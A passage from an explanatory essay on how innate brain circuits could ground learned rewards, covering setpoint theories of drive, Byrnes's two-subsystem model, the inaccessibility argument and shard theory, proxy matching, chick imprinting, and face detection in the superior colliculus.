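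### Who chooses the setpoints?

Keramati and Gutkin's proof works for any setpoint, including a fatal one. A rat with a temperature setpoint of 45 °C would maximise its reward by overheating. The theory therefore can't itself explain why setpoints are usually compatible with survival, which Keramati and Gutkin attribute to evolution. They suggest that drive measures how unusual a bodily state is for the species, so states that its members rarely survive produce a high drive.

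Some physiologists doubt that the body has setpoints at all. They think that a stable weight, for example, may be a *settling point*, where opposing processes happen to balance, as inflow and outflow do in a lake with a steady level. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe any such system mathematically as if it were minimising a drive. This is true, but the same description would fit the lake, so it can't show that a rat's brain computes its distance from a setpoint. Showing that requires separate evidence, such as the effect of thirst on dopamine responses to water.

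Dayan suggests a more general account, in which evolution might have given animals a function that estimates something like their expected lifetime from the state of their bodies, and rewards would be changes in that estimate. This would explain why different needs trade off against each other. But it would not explain why parents sacrifice themselves for their young, a limitation that Keramati and Gutkin also concede in their own theory.

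Pain doesn't fit so easily. If we treat it as a departure from a setpoint of zero pain, the reward for relief cancels most of the penalty for the pain. Suppose a shock raises drive from 0 to 16 and the pain is gone one step later. With γ = 0.9, the net loss is 16 − 0.9 × 16 = 1.6, and with less discounting it would be smaller. A rat should then accept a severe but brief shock in exchange for a little food, yet animals readily learn to avoid brief shocks. This cancellation may be right for a brief spell of hunger, which does little harm if a meal follows. Pain seems to work more like a punishment in its own right, perhaps because it warns of damage that relief won't undo.

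Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to novelty and company remains a key challenge. The hungry rats that crossed electrified grids to explore are hard for the theory to explain, since hunger should have made exploring less attractive. Dayan offers a partial explanation of curiosity. He and Aenne Brielmann proposed that the brain tracks how well its sensory system can process what it expects to see, and that we like a picture when seeing it makes the system better at this. The regulated quantity is then a state of the brain instead of the blood. Dayan admits that it is less clear how this kind of liking would lead to wanting.

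If we can invent a new setpoint for every reward, such as one for company with loneliness as the deficit, no evidence could show that the theory is wrong. Its claims about thirst are testable because we can measure the concentration of a rat's blood without knowing what the rat will work for. A setpoint for company would need a similar measure, and the rat's brain would also have to recognise its companions before it could compute the reward.

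## Innate signals as teachers of learned reward predictors

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed the most detailed account of how a brain could reward things it must first learn to recognise, such as the company of others. In his theory, simple innate signals train a large set of predictors, and hard-wired circuits compute reward from the predictions.

### Two subsystems

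Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they *learn from scratch*, meaning that their output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he calls the parts that learn from scratch the *Learning Subsystem* and the rest the *Steering Subsystem*:

| | Learning Subsystem | Steering Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum | Hypothalamus, brainstem |
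| Share of human brain volume | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| What the genome specifies | Learning rules and overall layout | The logic of each circuit |
| Where it processes vision | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus |
| Where it processes taste | Gustatory cortex | Gustatory nucleus of the medulla |

He compares the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that applies rules such as which forms to attach to a tax return from Texas. One innate rule might be that when the body is short of food, its circuits produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain.

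Each subsystem needs its own senses. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which often means a bird is diving at them, and they apparently have a detector in the brainstem wired directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that the genome couldn't have used the visual cortex as the detector, because the neurons there have no fixed meaning until the mouse has learned to see. The Learning Subsystem can pick up patterns that evolution could never have prepared for, such as the smell of one particular tree.

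Byrnes thinks both of his subsystems are at least half a billion years old. Even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to a region that learns, the mushroom body, and to a separate region, the lateral horn. His division resembles the "triune brain", a popular theory of the 1960s and 1970s in which newer mammalian layers sit on top of an old reptilian brain, but that theory is wrong about evolution, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the layers.

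### From a thought to a reward

Byrnes uses "thought" broadly, for whatever the brain's learned model of the world is representing at a given moment. It could be a perception, a memory or a plan. Each thought passes through a loop:

1. The Learning Subsystem settles on a thought, such as "I'm about to eat that sweet". The concepts in the thought are learned, but the algorithm that learned them is innate.
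2. Trained predictors called *thought assessors* each turn the thought into a number. One might estimate how much the animal is about to salivate, and another how much pain it is about to feel. The genome determines which signal each assessor predicts, and the animal learns which thoughts predict that signal.
3. The numbers form a *scorecard*, which may have hundreds or thousands of entries. The list of entries is innate and the numbers are learned.
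4. Innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem combine the scorecard with current signals from the body, such as hunger and pain. They can release hormones or trigger reflexes, and they also rate the thought as a whole. Byrnes calls this rating *valence*.
5. A thought with high valence persists and begins to control behaviour. One with low valence disappears, and another thought replaces it. This selection process is innate, but the animal learns to produce thoughts that score well.
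6. A moment later, the Steering Subsystem sends each assessor the actual level of the signal it was predicting. This *ground-truth signal* comes from innate circuitry, and the assessor uses it to correct its prediction.

The scorecard lets a fixed circuit respond to thoughts that no ancestor ever had. For example, an input for "sweet taste expected soon" lets the circuit respond to the thought of a sweet shop without a separate input for "sweet shop".

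Valence serves as the reward in this scheme, but Byrnes describes it as a mixture of reward and value because it includes forecasts. It also depends on what the animal is thinking, whereas a textbook reward depends only on states and actions. A rat could therefore find a plan rewarding before it moves. The fifth step implies that animals compare some options by thinking of them one after another. Byrnes cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007), which suggest that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines each route in turn.

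One of the assessors predicts valence itself. The innate circuits usually follow its estimate, but they can override it. Byrnes uses this to explain why the rats went straight to the salt lever the first time their bodies seemed to need salt. The valence assessor had learned that the lever led to something unpleasant, but another assessor predicted a salty taste, and an innate circuit gives that prediction a high value when the body is short of salt. Byrnes's version lets the innate circuits combine predictions in more complicated ways than Millidge and colleagues' weighted sum of values, which makes it more flexible but harder to test.

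### From the first taste to the menu

People salivate by innate reflex when food touches the tongue, but they must learn to salivate at a word on a menu. Suppose a woman at a restaurant reads the word "laksa" on the menu, looks at the photo beside it, and orders the dish, a noodle soup she has never tried. Later she sees the bowl, and then she tastes the soup.

We can measure her salivation on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that each correction closes half the gap between an assessor's prediction and the signal that follows. We also assume that the photo and the bowl activate the same concept.

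Each assessor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, so it can't connect the menu directly to a taste half an hour later. To solve this, Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem uses the assessor's own output as the signal when it has no better information. The salivation that the photo produces can then be the target for the name, which she read just before.

| Visit | On reading the name | On seeing the photo or the bowl | On tasting the soup |
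|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Fourth | 5 | 8.75 | 10 |

On the first visit, her mouth waters only when she tastes the soup. The assessor had predicted 0 when she saw the bowl, so it raises that prediction to 5. On the second visit, the photo makes her mouth water, and half of this response carries over to the name. By the fourth visit, she salivates when she reads the name. These updates have the same form as learning from reward prediction errors with γ = 1, except that the assessor predicts salivation instead of reward.

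In this example, only the reflex that responds to the taste and the rule for correcting predictions had to be innate. She learned to recognise the bowl, the photo and the word, and the assessor learned how well each predicts salivation.

The assessor would also lower predictions that were too high. If the soup no longer triggered salivation, the assessor's response to the bowl would fall first, followed by its response to the name. The table leaves out the wait between the photo and the food, when the lack of any taste should slightly weaken the prediction.

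What she orders depends on how hungry she is as well as on the scorecard. If she has just had lunch, the assessors could still predict the same delicious taste. But the innate circuits would combine this prediction with her low hunger and give the plan a lower valence, so she could lose interest in laksa without learning anything new about it.

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell in much the same way, so this kind of learning certainly happens. But a single predictor of salivation could explain that result, so it isn't strong evidence for Byrnes's theory, which makes the more distinctive claim that the brain runs many such predictors in parallel and feeds them all into innate circuits that compute reward.

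### How an insult could hurt

Reactions to insults are harder to explain than reactions to soup, because no innate reflex corresponds to an insult in the way that the taste reflex corresponds to food. The same words can be an insult from a stranger and a joke from a friend. In the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes uses being insulted as an example of a learned concept that somehow has to trigger innate reactions. He calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, because the brain's learned concepts carry no labels that innate circuits could use to find the right one. His solution has four parts.

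The first is a set of crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to other people's faces, voices and touch. Byrnes expects them to make mistakes, just as an innate spider detector might respond to a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. When a detector fires, it triggers a *social attention reflex*, which briefly shifts the person's attention.

There is independent evidence that the human brainstem does some visual detection. *Visual looming is a primitive for human emotion* (Thieu, Ayzenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that the superior colliculus represents objects looming towards the viewer, and that these representations predict when infants blink defensively. The evidence that the brainstem detects faces is weaker. *The human superior colliculus encodes looming* (Thieu, 2025) suggests that information about static objects may reach the colliculus through the cortex.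 If that is true of faces, the brainstem's face detector may depend partly on what the cortex has learned.

The second ingredient is supervised learning, which Byrnes places mainly in the amygdala and nearby regions. Predictors there learn which thoughts tend to accompany an innate reaction, so that the thought alone can trigger it. This is how someone can become nervous when told a spider is behind them. Similarly, thinking about a person can trigger the social attention reflex even when that person isn't there.

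The third ingredient combines involuntary attention with changes in learning rate. Besides concepts for things in the world, people learn concepts for their own bodily feelings. Byrnes proposes a predictor that takes these feeling concepts as input and learns only while the person is attending to their own body. If its target is the innate signal for displeasure, it will learn which of the unlabelled concepts go with displeasure. He calls it an *interoceptive concept finder*, after interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

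The fourth ingredient uses this predictor to detect what someone else is feeling. Suppose that Ana meets Zoe, who is scowling:

1. Zoe's face triggers Ana's social attention reflex, which draws Ana's attention to Zoe and away from her own body.
2. Ana's feeling concepts no longer have to match what she herself feels. Because she has learned that scowls go with displeasure, her concept of displeasure becomes active.
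3. The concept finder responds as it would if Ana were displeased.
4. Because the reflex is active, the innate circuits treat this response as information about Zoe.

The concept finder's learning rate has to be zero at this point. Otherwise, each meeting in which Zoe was displeased and Ana felt no displeasure of her own would weaken the learned connection. With the learning rule from the restaurant example, three such meetings would reduce the concept finder's response to an eighth of its original strength.

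Another innate signal tracks whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy, and determines whether her apparent feelings are good or bad for Ana:

| | Zoe seems pleased | Zoe seems displeased |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe is a friend | Positive valence | Negative valence |
| Zoe is an enemy | Negative valence | Positive valence |

Ana's physiological arousal scales the effect, and it is higher when an encounter feels important. Her boss's displeasure therefore affects her more than a neighbour's, even if she likes them equally.

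Byrnes argues that this circuit also makes people want to be liked. Other people set off the reflex most strongly when they look at us or speak to us, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. The circuit predicts that angry words from a friend or a boss will hurt, and that an enemy's insult will hurt if the enemy enjoys delivering it but be faintly satisfying if the enemy is furious. These predictions seem plausible, but the circuit can't easily explain why a friend's cheerful contempt hurts, unless the listener senses displeasure behind the cheerfulness or stops seeing the speaker as a friend.

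A critic quoted in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* doubted that attention could control learning so precisely. If a spider lands on an exercise bike, the critic argued, the person will also be attending to the bike, so they should become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes largely accepts this, but replies that a single incident makes the bike only weak evidence of danger, probably too weak to notice, and that later encounters with harmless bikes will erase the effect.

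A commenter suggests a simpler mechanism, in which innate circuits detect emotions from facial expressions. Byrnes replies that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That counts against a mechanism that relies on faces alone, but voices could still provide innate cues. Rats sometimes free a trapped companion, but only one they are friendly towards. Byrnes similarly concedes that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, without working out how the other rat feels.

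### Evidence from cell types

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, offer a different kind of support for the two subsystems. They use atlases of the whole mouse brain, published in 2023, that sort neurons into thousands of types by the genes they express. They compare the number of types in each region with the number of neurons there.

The brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum have the greatest variety of neuron types, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types in slightly different proportions, whereas most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be much more diverse, including Richard Masland, who estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

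Chen and Macosko attribute the pattern to what each subsystem does. A learning region can double in size while adding few new cell types, because a general learning algorithm can be scaled up by repeating the same module. Innate behaviours each need their own circuitry. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and adjusts for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. They therefore propose that the number of cell types rises faster than the number of neurons in the Steering Subsystem, but more slowly than the number of neurons in the Learning Subsystem.

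They also cite experiments in which stimulating different cell groups in the rodent Steering Subsystem can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation. These experiments are more direct evidence about reward than the number of cell types, since a region could need many types just to control swallowing and breathing. Uniform cell types in the cortex also don't prove that it starts without innate content, because the genome might wire the same types together differently in different places.

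The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes, whom Chen and Macosko thank for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for helping during the writing. The atlases are separate work by several groups, so the pattern of cell types is better supported than the explanation for it. We can't tell from either whether thought assessors exist.

### What is established and what is conjecture

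Byrnes builds on findings that most neuroscientists would accept, but his theory goes well beyond them:

| Well supported | Byrnes's hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem control innate responses and bodily needs | These regions contain all of the brain's innate drives |
| Experience shapes the cortex | The cortex and most other regions start with no useful content |
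| Many dopamine neurons signal something close to a reward prediction error | Other error signals train hundreds or thousands of assessors |
| Animals learn to salivate or become afraid at new cues | Innate circuits compute valence from a scorecard of predictions |
| The superior colliculus responds to looming objects | Brainstem detectors trigger a social attention reflex that also controls learning |

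Of the claims in the right-hand column, Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems "rock-solid" and is equally confident about innate detectors and short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and learning rate, and describes the circuits for particular social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. In May 2026 he rewrote his account of learning rates because he had decided that his main example was partly wrong.

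He also doesn't know where several of the components are. The interoceptive concept finder, for example, might be in the medial prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex, the insula or somewhere else. He suggests that neuroscientists could look for the social attention reflex by finding the brainstem's face detector and testing each group of cells it sends signals to. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would make the search easier.

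### The limits of innate targets

An assessor can learn to predict a signal only if something innate produces that signal. The salivation assessor learned about laksa because the brainstem already responded to the taste. A critic could therefore object that the scheme attaches existing reactions to new cues but can't make anyone care about something innate circuits don't already detect.

Byrnes accepts part of this. If Ana works out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, Ana's Steering Subsystem can't use the information because it has no signal for saxophones. He concludes that social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think, and he believes this matches everyday experience. An innate reaction to another person's mistaken belief, for example, would be evidence against the theory.

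He answers the rest of the objection by arguing that innate circuits can get new signals from old predictors used in new circumstances. Ana has no sense organ that detects Zoe's displeasure, but she has an innate signal for her own, and that signal trains a predictor that can also respond to Zoe's. The predictor's response can then serve as a ground-truth signal for training further predictors, so that Ana comes to care about Zoe's happiness even when Zoe is absent.

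This extends what an agent can learn from innate signals, but it loses some of the error correction that made the restaurant example work. The next spoonful corrects a wrong prediction about the soup. If Ana mistakes Zoe's politeness for pleasure, no innate signal will correct her, because none of her circuits has access to what Zoe feels. She can discover the mistake only by learning more about Zoe, for instance by noticing that Zoe has stopped returning her calls.

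## Can simple innate circuits pick out learned concepts?

Byrnes's symbol grounding problem is especially hard for concepts such as death and friendship. No sense organ detects either, so it is unclear how inherited circuitry could attach fear or reward to them.

### The inaccessibility argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that the genome can't directly make anyone afraid of death. His argument runs roughly as follows:

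1. People learn the concept of death, and the genome can't predict which neurons will encode it.
2. To respond directly to the concept, an innate circuit would have to detect activity in those neurons.
3. Evolution can wire a circuit in advance only to signals that arrive at predictable places, such as the outputs of the retina.
4. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.
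5. If people fear death, the fear must come from simpler innate machinery that acts through learning.

Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. She would struggle to write a reward function that counts the trees in the AI's learned model of the world, because she has to write it before training, when that model doesn't exist and she can't predict which parts of the network will come to represent trees. The genome likewise has to specify its circuits before a child knows anything about death.

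Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, status, cheating on a partner and money already wasted on a bad plan. He accepts that genes influence all of these, because they influence the whole brain, just as the engineer influences the whole network through her choice of algorithm and data. He also accepts that a detector for cute faces could be innate, since it could work from the retina's signals.

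A critic could reject the first premise on the grounds that most people learn to see edges, then shapes, then people, and similar brains might store these concepts in similar places. An innate circuit could then read the concept of a person from its usual location. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop a very different cortical layout, so the circuit would read from the wrong place, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. So people can come to care about others without help from such a circuit, though it might still contribute in sighted people. Byrnes argues more simply that even if two people store a concept within the same millimetre of cortex, they are unlikely to use the same neurons.

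The second premise is more doubtful. An innate circuit might not need a concept's location built in if learning can find it. Turner put the chance that evolution had produced such a workaround below 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3.

Other critics point out that animals sought food and avoided danger long before they had a cortex. Evolution could have used signals from the body to link the newer learning regions to these older control systems. For example, when someone sees a stranger with a knife, the older systems produce a racing heart, and the cortex learns to predict it. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Learning of this kind would connect a concept to a bodily reaction only if the two regularly occur together, and the genome would not have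 selected the concept.

### Shard theory

If the genome can't point to friendship, people need some other way to come to value it. Turner and Quintin Pope proposed one, which they call *shard theory*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, illustrates it with a friend's smile:

1. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and the smile activates an innate reward circuit.
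2. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit your friend or to tell the joke.
3. The strengthened thoughts generalise to similar situations.
4. The next time your friend is nearby, they push you towards spending time together.

The result is a "friendship-shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Pope and Turner think that human values consist of many such shards. You value your friend because your thoughts about your friend were active when the reward arrived. The innate circuit only had to respond to the smile, not identify those thoughts.

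In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits evaluate each new thought, whereas in shard theory past rewards have already built the tendency to act. A shard could therefore keep influencing someone, at least for a while, after the reward that created it stopped.

The theory explains why values depend on context, and why two people with similar reward circuits can love different things. It does less well at explaining values that nearly everyone shares. Pope and Turner can attribute these to similar rewards and childhoods, but almost any value can be explained that way after the fact. A stricter test would be to change which thoughts precede an animal's reward and see whether its values change to match.

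### Genes and political opinions

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that shard theory gives genes too small a role. His main evidence is *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and the family people grew up in usually made little difference. Miller reports that political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and that religious and moral values are also partly heritable.

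Pope was surprised that anyone saw a conflict. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He and Turner were making a claim about how genes influence values, and heritability doesn't show how.

For example, suppose one variant of a gene makes a friend's smile twice as rewarding as another variant does. Over the years, people with the first variant would probably form stronger habits of seeking out friends. A twin study would then show that attachment to friends is heritable, even though the gene affects only the response to a smile. The study would give the same result if the gene somehow acted on the concept of friendship itself.

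Miller adds that heritability often rises with age. For general intelligence, he cites estimates of about 20 per cent in infancy and 80 per cent in adulthood. He argues that genetic influence should fade with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and everything else came from experience. Byrnes expects it to grow even then. He imagines a child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears any at home. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to find the ideas that suit her. Innate rewards can also change with development, as sex drive does at puberty.

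Miller's third argument is that Turner's reasoning would also rule out the evolution of organs. Spines and hearts evolved without the genome "scanning" them. Genetic variation produces slightly different bodies, and selection keeps the ones that work. Miller suggests that a fear of death could have evolved in the same way. But a heart forms in the same place in every embryo, so selection can shape what connects to it. Experience determines which neurons represent a learned concept, so a connection that reached the right ones in a parent might reach the wrong ones in a child.

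Miller also cites brain scans that show genetic influences on the wiring of the whole cortex. Byrnes's theory allows for this, since only the fine connections within each area have to start out random. Similarly, engineers design the arrangement of layers in an image-recognition network but usually start training from random weights.

The twin studies show that genes have more than a small effect on values, but they fit shard theory about as well as they fit Miller's view. Miller would have much stronger evidence if a genetic variant changed one abstract value without changing any simpler reward or how people learn or pay attention.

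### Fear of snakes and spiders

Innate circuits might influence what animals learn without responding to a concept. Many psychologists now think that people are born with a tendency to notice the shapes of snakes and spiders, which makes fear of these animals easy to learn. Psychologists once commonly explained the fear itself as inborn.

Suppose a child who at first fears neither snakes nor flowers has several frightening experiences with both in view. If the child attends mostly to the snake, each fright might close 40 per cent of the gap between the child's current fear of the snake and the maximum, compared with 10 per cent for the flower. After three frights, the snake would produce 78 per cent of the maximum fear and the flower 27 per cent. The innate bias would only need to draw the child's attention to the snake, without identifying it as dangerous.

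Around 1990, the psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka ran experiments that fit this account. They showed laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys videos edited so that another monkey seemed to react with fear to either a toy snake or flowers. The viewers learned to fear snakes but not flowers. In 2009, Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed human infants films of snakes and other animals, paired with a frightened or happy voice. The infants looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, but the snakes alone didn't seem to scare them.

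Neither result proves that the bias is in attention. The monkeys might have looked at the snake and the flowers equally and still connected the snake with fear more easily. A 2017 study by Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found that six-month-old infants' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders and snakes than at pictures of flowers and fish. This suggests some innate arousal, though pupils also widen when people pay closer attention.

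The evidence from adults is less consistent. If people are predisposed to fear snakes and spiders, a fear of them learned in the laboratory should be harder to unlearn than a fear of flowers. Early studies found this, but a 2018 review by Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found little consistent support for it in later experiments.

Even if the attention account is right about snakes, it works only for things with a recognisable appearance. Death has no particular appearance, and a person who is cheating you may look much like one who isn't.

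### Matching a crude detector to a concept

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, argues that evolution did find a way to connect innate circuits to learned concepts. He calls it *correlation-guided proxy matching*, and it works like this:

1. An older part of the brain has a simple, innate detector that fires roughly when the concept applies. For a chick's mother, it might respond to anything large that moves nearby.
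2. A newer part of the brain learns to represent the world, without needing any reward to do so. One of its representations comes to stand for the mother hen.
3. During a critical period, the brain finds the learned representation whose activity best matches the detector's.
4. The brain connects that representation to the innate response, such as following.
5. The learned representation keeps improving and gradually replaces the detector.

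Suppose we observe a chick at 100 moments. The hen is in view at 25 of them. The detector fires at 24 of those 25 moments and at 6 others, when a dog or a farmer walks past.

| Learned representation | Moments when it is active | Moments when the detector is active too | Correlation with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hen | 25 | 24 | 0.83 |
| Other chicks | 60 | 20 | 0.09 |
| The food dish | 25 | 8 | 0.03 |

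The representation of the hen is the best match, so it comes to determine what the chick follows. The chick then stops following dogs and farmers, and follows the hen even when the detector misses her. The genome does not have to specify which neurons will represent the hen.

But the chick might also learn to represent "anything large that moves nearby". That representation would correlate perfectly with the detector's output, so it would be chosen over the representation of the hen. Matching by correlation favours whatever the detector responds to, even when the detector responds to the wrong things. The device in an earlier example that learned from shoves had a similar problem, since it could mistake surprise for disapproval.

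Cannell recognised a version of this problem in a discussion with Byrnes, using the example of training an accurate cat detector on labels from a poor one. He suggested that the brain should also favour categories that fit its general model of the world. Hens resemble each other in many ways, while large moving things have little else in common, so the brain would favour "hen" over "large moving thing". This might work, but success would then depend much more on which categories the brain finds natural and less on the detector.

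Another objection, from Turner, was that chicks can see and hear their mothers, so imprinting doesn't show that the genome can pick out a concept like "someone is cheating me". He couldn't think of a plausible simple signal that could stand in for cheating.

Cannell suggests that innate circuits could pick out learned concepts in stages. For jealousy, innate circuits might first direct a person's attraction toward someone in particular. Other circuits detect smiles, laughter, touch and where people are looking. When these occur together between the loved one and a rival, they might be enough to pick out the learned concept of one being attracted to the other. He notes that people sometimes get angry at objects, which is the kind of mistake a crude detector would make. No experiment has traced these stages, and each added stage is another chance to select the wrong concept.

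Cannell doesn't think a detector is needed to explain the fear of death. He believes much human behaviour comes from a general drive for *empowerment*, the ability to affect what happens later. A dead person can't affect anything, so anyone with this drive who understood death would want to avoid it. Byrnes also doubts that people have an innate fear of death as such. Theories of innate pointing may therefore not have to explain the fear of death, Turner's main example.

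### What chicks follow

Imprinting is the best natural test of proxy matching. Soon after hatching, a chick or duckling learns to follow a particular object, usually its mother. In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz raised goslings that followed him instead of a goose. In the laboratory, chicks will imprint on a rotating red box.

We would expect these errors if a crude detector selects the target. A person or a box can be large, close and moving, and a chick that sees no hen in its first days has no better target. Once imprinted, a chick follows the particular object it imprinted on rather than any large thing that moves.

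Other experiments complicate this explanation. In 1985, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn kept chicks in the dark after hatching, then exposed some to a red box and others to a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. They tested the chicks' preferences two hours or a day later. Exposure affected the preferences of both groups, but attraction to the fowl grew with time, even in chicks that had seen neither object.

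Johnson and Horn later found that the chicks were responding to the arrangement of the head and neck. The chicks liked a fowl with jumbled body parts as much as an intact one if the head and neck stayed together. They also had no clear preference for a fowl over a stuffed duck or polecat, even though polecats prey on chickens. Chicks seem to have evolved a detector for heads in general.

Chicks therefore have an innate detector for something like a mother, as Cannell's theory requires, but this detector can't have led them to imprint on the box, because the box has no head. Cannell would need to add another detector, such as the one for large moving things.

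His final step, in which the learned representation replaces the detector, is harder to support. In 1984, Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a part of the chick forebrain needed for imprinting. Chicks trained on the box then failed to prefer it, while chicks trained on the fowl still largely preferred the fowl. The innate preference evidently still worked without the learned one, which suggests two separate systems. Perhaps the detector keeps the chick near hens, and the chick then learns about the hen it sees most. The detector would then only bias the chick's attention, and the brain wouldn't need to match one representation to another.

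### Newborns and faces

Human newborns have a similar preference. In 1975, Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 infants with a median age of nine minutes. The infants turned their heads and eyes further to follow a schematic face than a scrambled face or a blank board. They had seen almost nothing before the test, so they could hardly have learned the preference.

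Many researchers doubted this result until Johnson and colleagues repeated it in two maternity hospitals in 1991. But in 1999, Margaret Easterbrook and colleagues found that newborns followed faces and scrambled faces about equally far. Most other experiments have found that newborns have some preference for face-like patterns, but they may not be responding to the face itself. Chiara Turati, Francesca Simion and colleagues found in 2002 that newborns prefer patterns with more features in the upper half, even if the patterns look nothing like faces.

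A top-heavy detector would often be wrong, but it might be good enough for proxy matching. Newborns spend much of their time near faces, and few other things around them move, make sounds and have more detail at the top. Johnson and colleagues found that infants' tendency to follow schematic faces declined in the second month, about when we might expect a learned representation to start taking over. But the decline could also happen because the maturing cortex suppresses the reflex, without ever having used it to find faces.

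Animals raised without seeing faces could provide a better test, but two such experiments gave conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces. In 2008 he reported that they still preferred photographs of faces to photographs of other objects. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not look preferentially at faces. These monkeys also lacked *face patches*, regions of the cortex that respond most strongly to faces, although they had developed regions for other categories.

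Arcaro's result shows that seeing faces is necessary for the cortex to form, or at least to keep, its regions specialised for faces. It is weaker evidence against a face detector present at birth, because the detector might fade if the animal never sees a face. But a theory that allows for this fading fits both experiments, so neither tests it.

### A face detector in the midbrain

If primates have an innate face detector, a likely place for it is the superior colliculus, the part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, lists the superior colliculus, the pulvinar and the amygdala as regions outside the cortex that respond to faces.

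In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) recorded from 222 superior colliculus neurons in two macaques as the monkeys viewed 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the five groups of images for contrast, size and fineness of detail, so that these properties couldn't explain a preference.

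The neurons began to respond after about 40 milliseconds. At 60 milliseconds, about half of them distinguished between categories, and nearly all of these responded most strongly to faces. A computer program trained on the neurons' activity could then tell faces from other images 80 per cent of the time, rising to 92 per cent at 100 milliseconds. Face-selective regions of the cortex typically start to distinguish objects only after 80 to 100 milliseconds, so the colliculus's earlier response to faces can't depend on signals from them.

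That makes it a good candidate for Cannell's crude detector. It also picked up little detail, which fits that role. From the early activity, the program could tell upright faces from upside-down ones only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the signal came straight from the retina. They temporarily silenced part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. The colliculus almost stopped responding to all images, including faces. The face signal therefore seems to pass through the visual cortex, most likely through its first stage, V1.

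This counts against a strict division between innate detectors and a cortex that learns from scratch, but it doesn't show that monkeys learn the face preference. V1 represents simple features such as edges in an orderly map of the visual field, so evolution might be able to wire a face detector to V1 in advance. Yu and colleagues used a simple model of V1 to separate faces from other images with about 80 per cent accuracy, but they trained the part that separated them on labelled images. Their model shows that V1 carries enough information to detect faces, but not whether the colliculus inherits or learns its way of using that information. The recordings don't settle this either, because they all came from adult monkeys that had seen many faces.

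The colliculus may also respond to objects in general. In *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, Bogadhi and Hafed (2023) compared neurons' responses to images of objects from seven categories with their responses to scrambled versions that had the same brightness and fineness of detail. Every type of neuron they identified responded preferentially to the unscrambled images. Both findings could be true if the neurons detect many kinds of objects and respond most strongly to faces.

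More recent recordings suggest that some of these neurons also respond to emotion. In *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found that facial expressions affected 10 to 15 per cent of neurons after about 50 milliseconds. Most of these responded best to threat or fear. About half of the neurons again preferred faces, but this replication came from the same laboratory. In a September 2026 preprint, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, the same team described two largely separate groups of neurons, one with a fast preference for threat and one with a slower preference for fear.

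An innate detector for threatening faces would be more useful than one for faces alone, because the rest of the brain could use its signal to learn that a particular individual is dangerous. It would also make it more plausible that innate circuits read emotions directly from expressions, which is a simpler explanation of social instincts than Byrnes's. But an adult monkey has had years to learn what a threatening face means, so recordings from newborns would be much stronger evidence that the detector is innate.

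### How to tell the accounts apart

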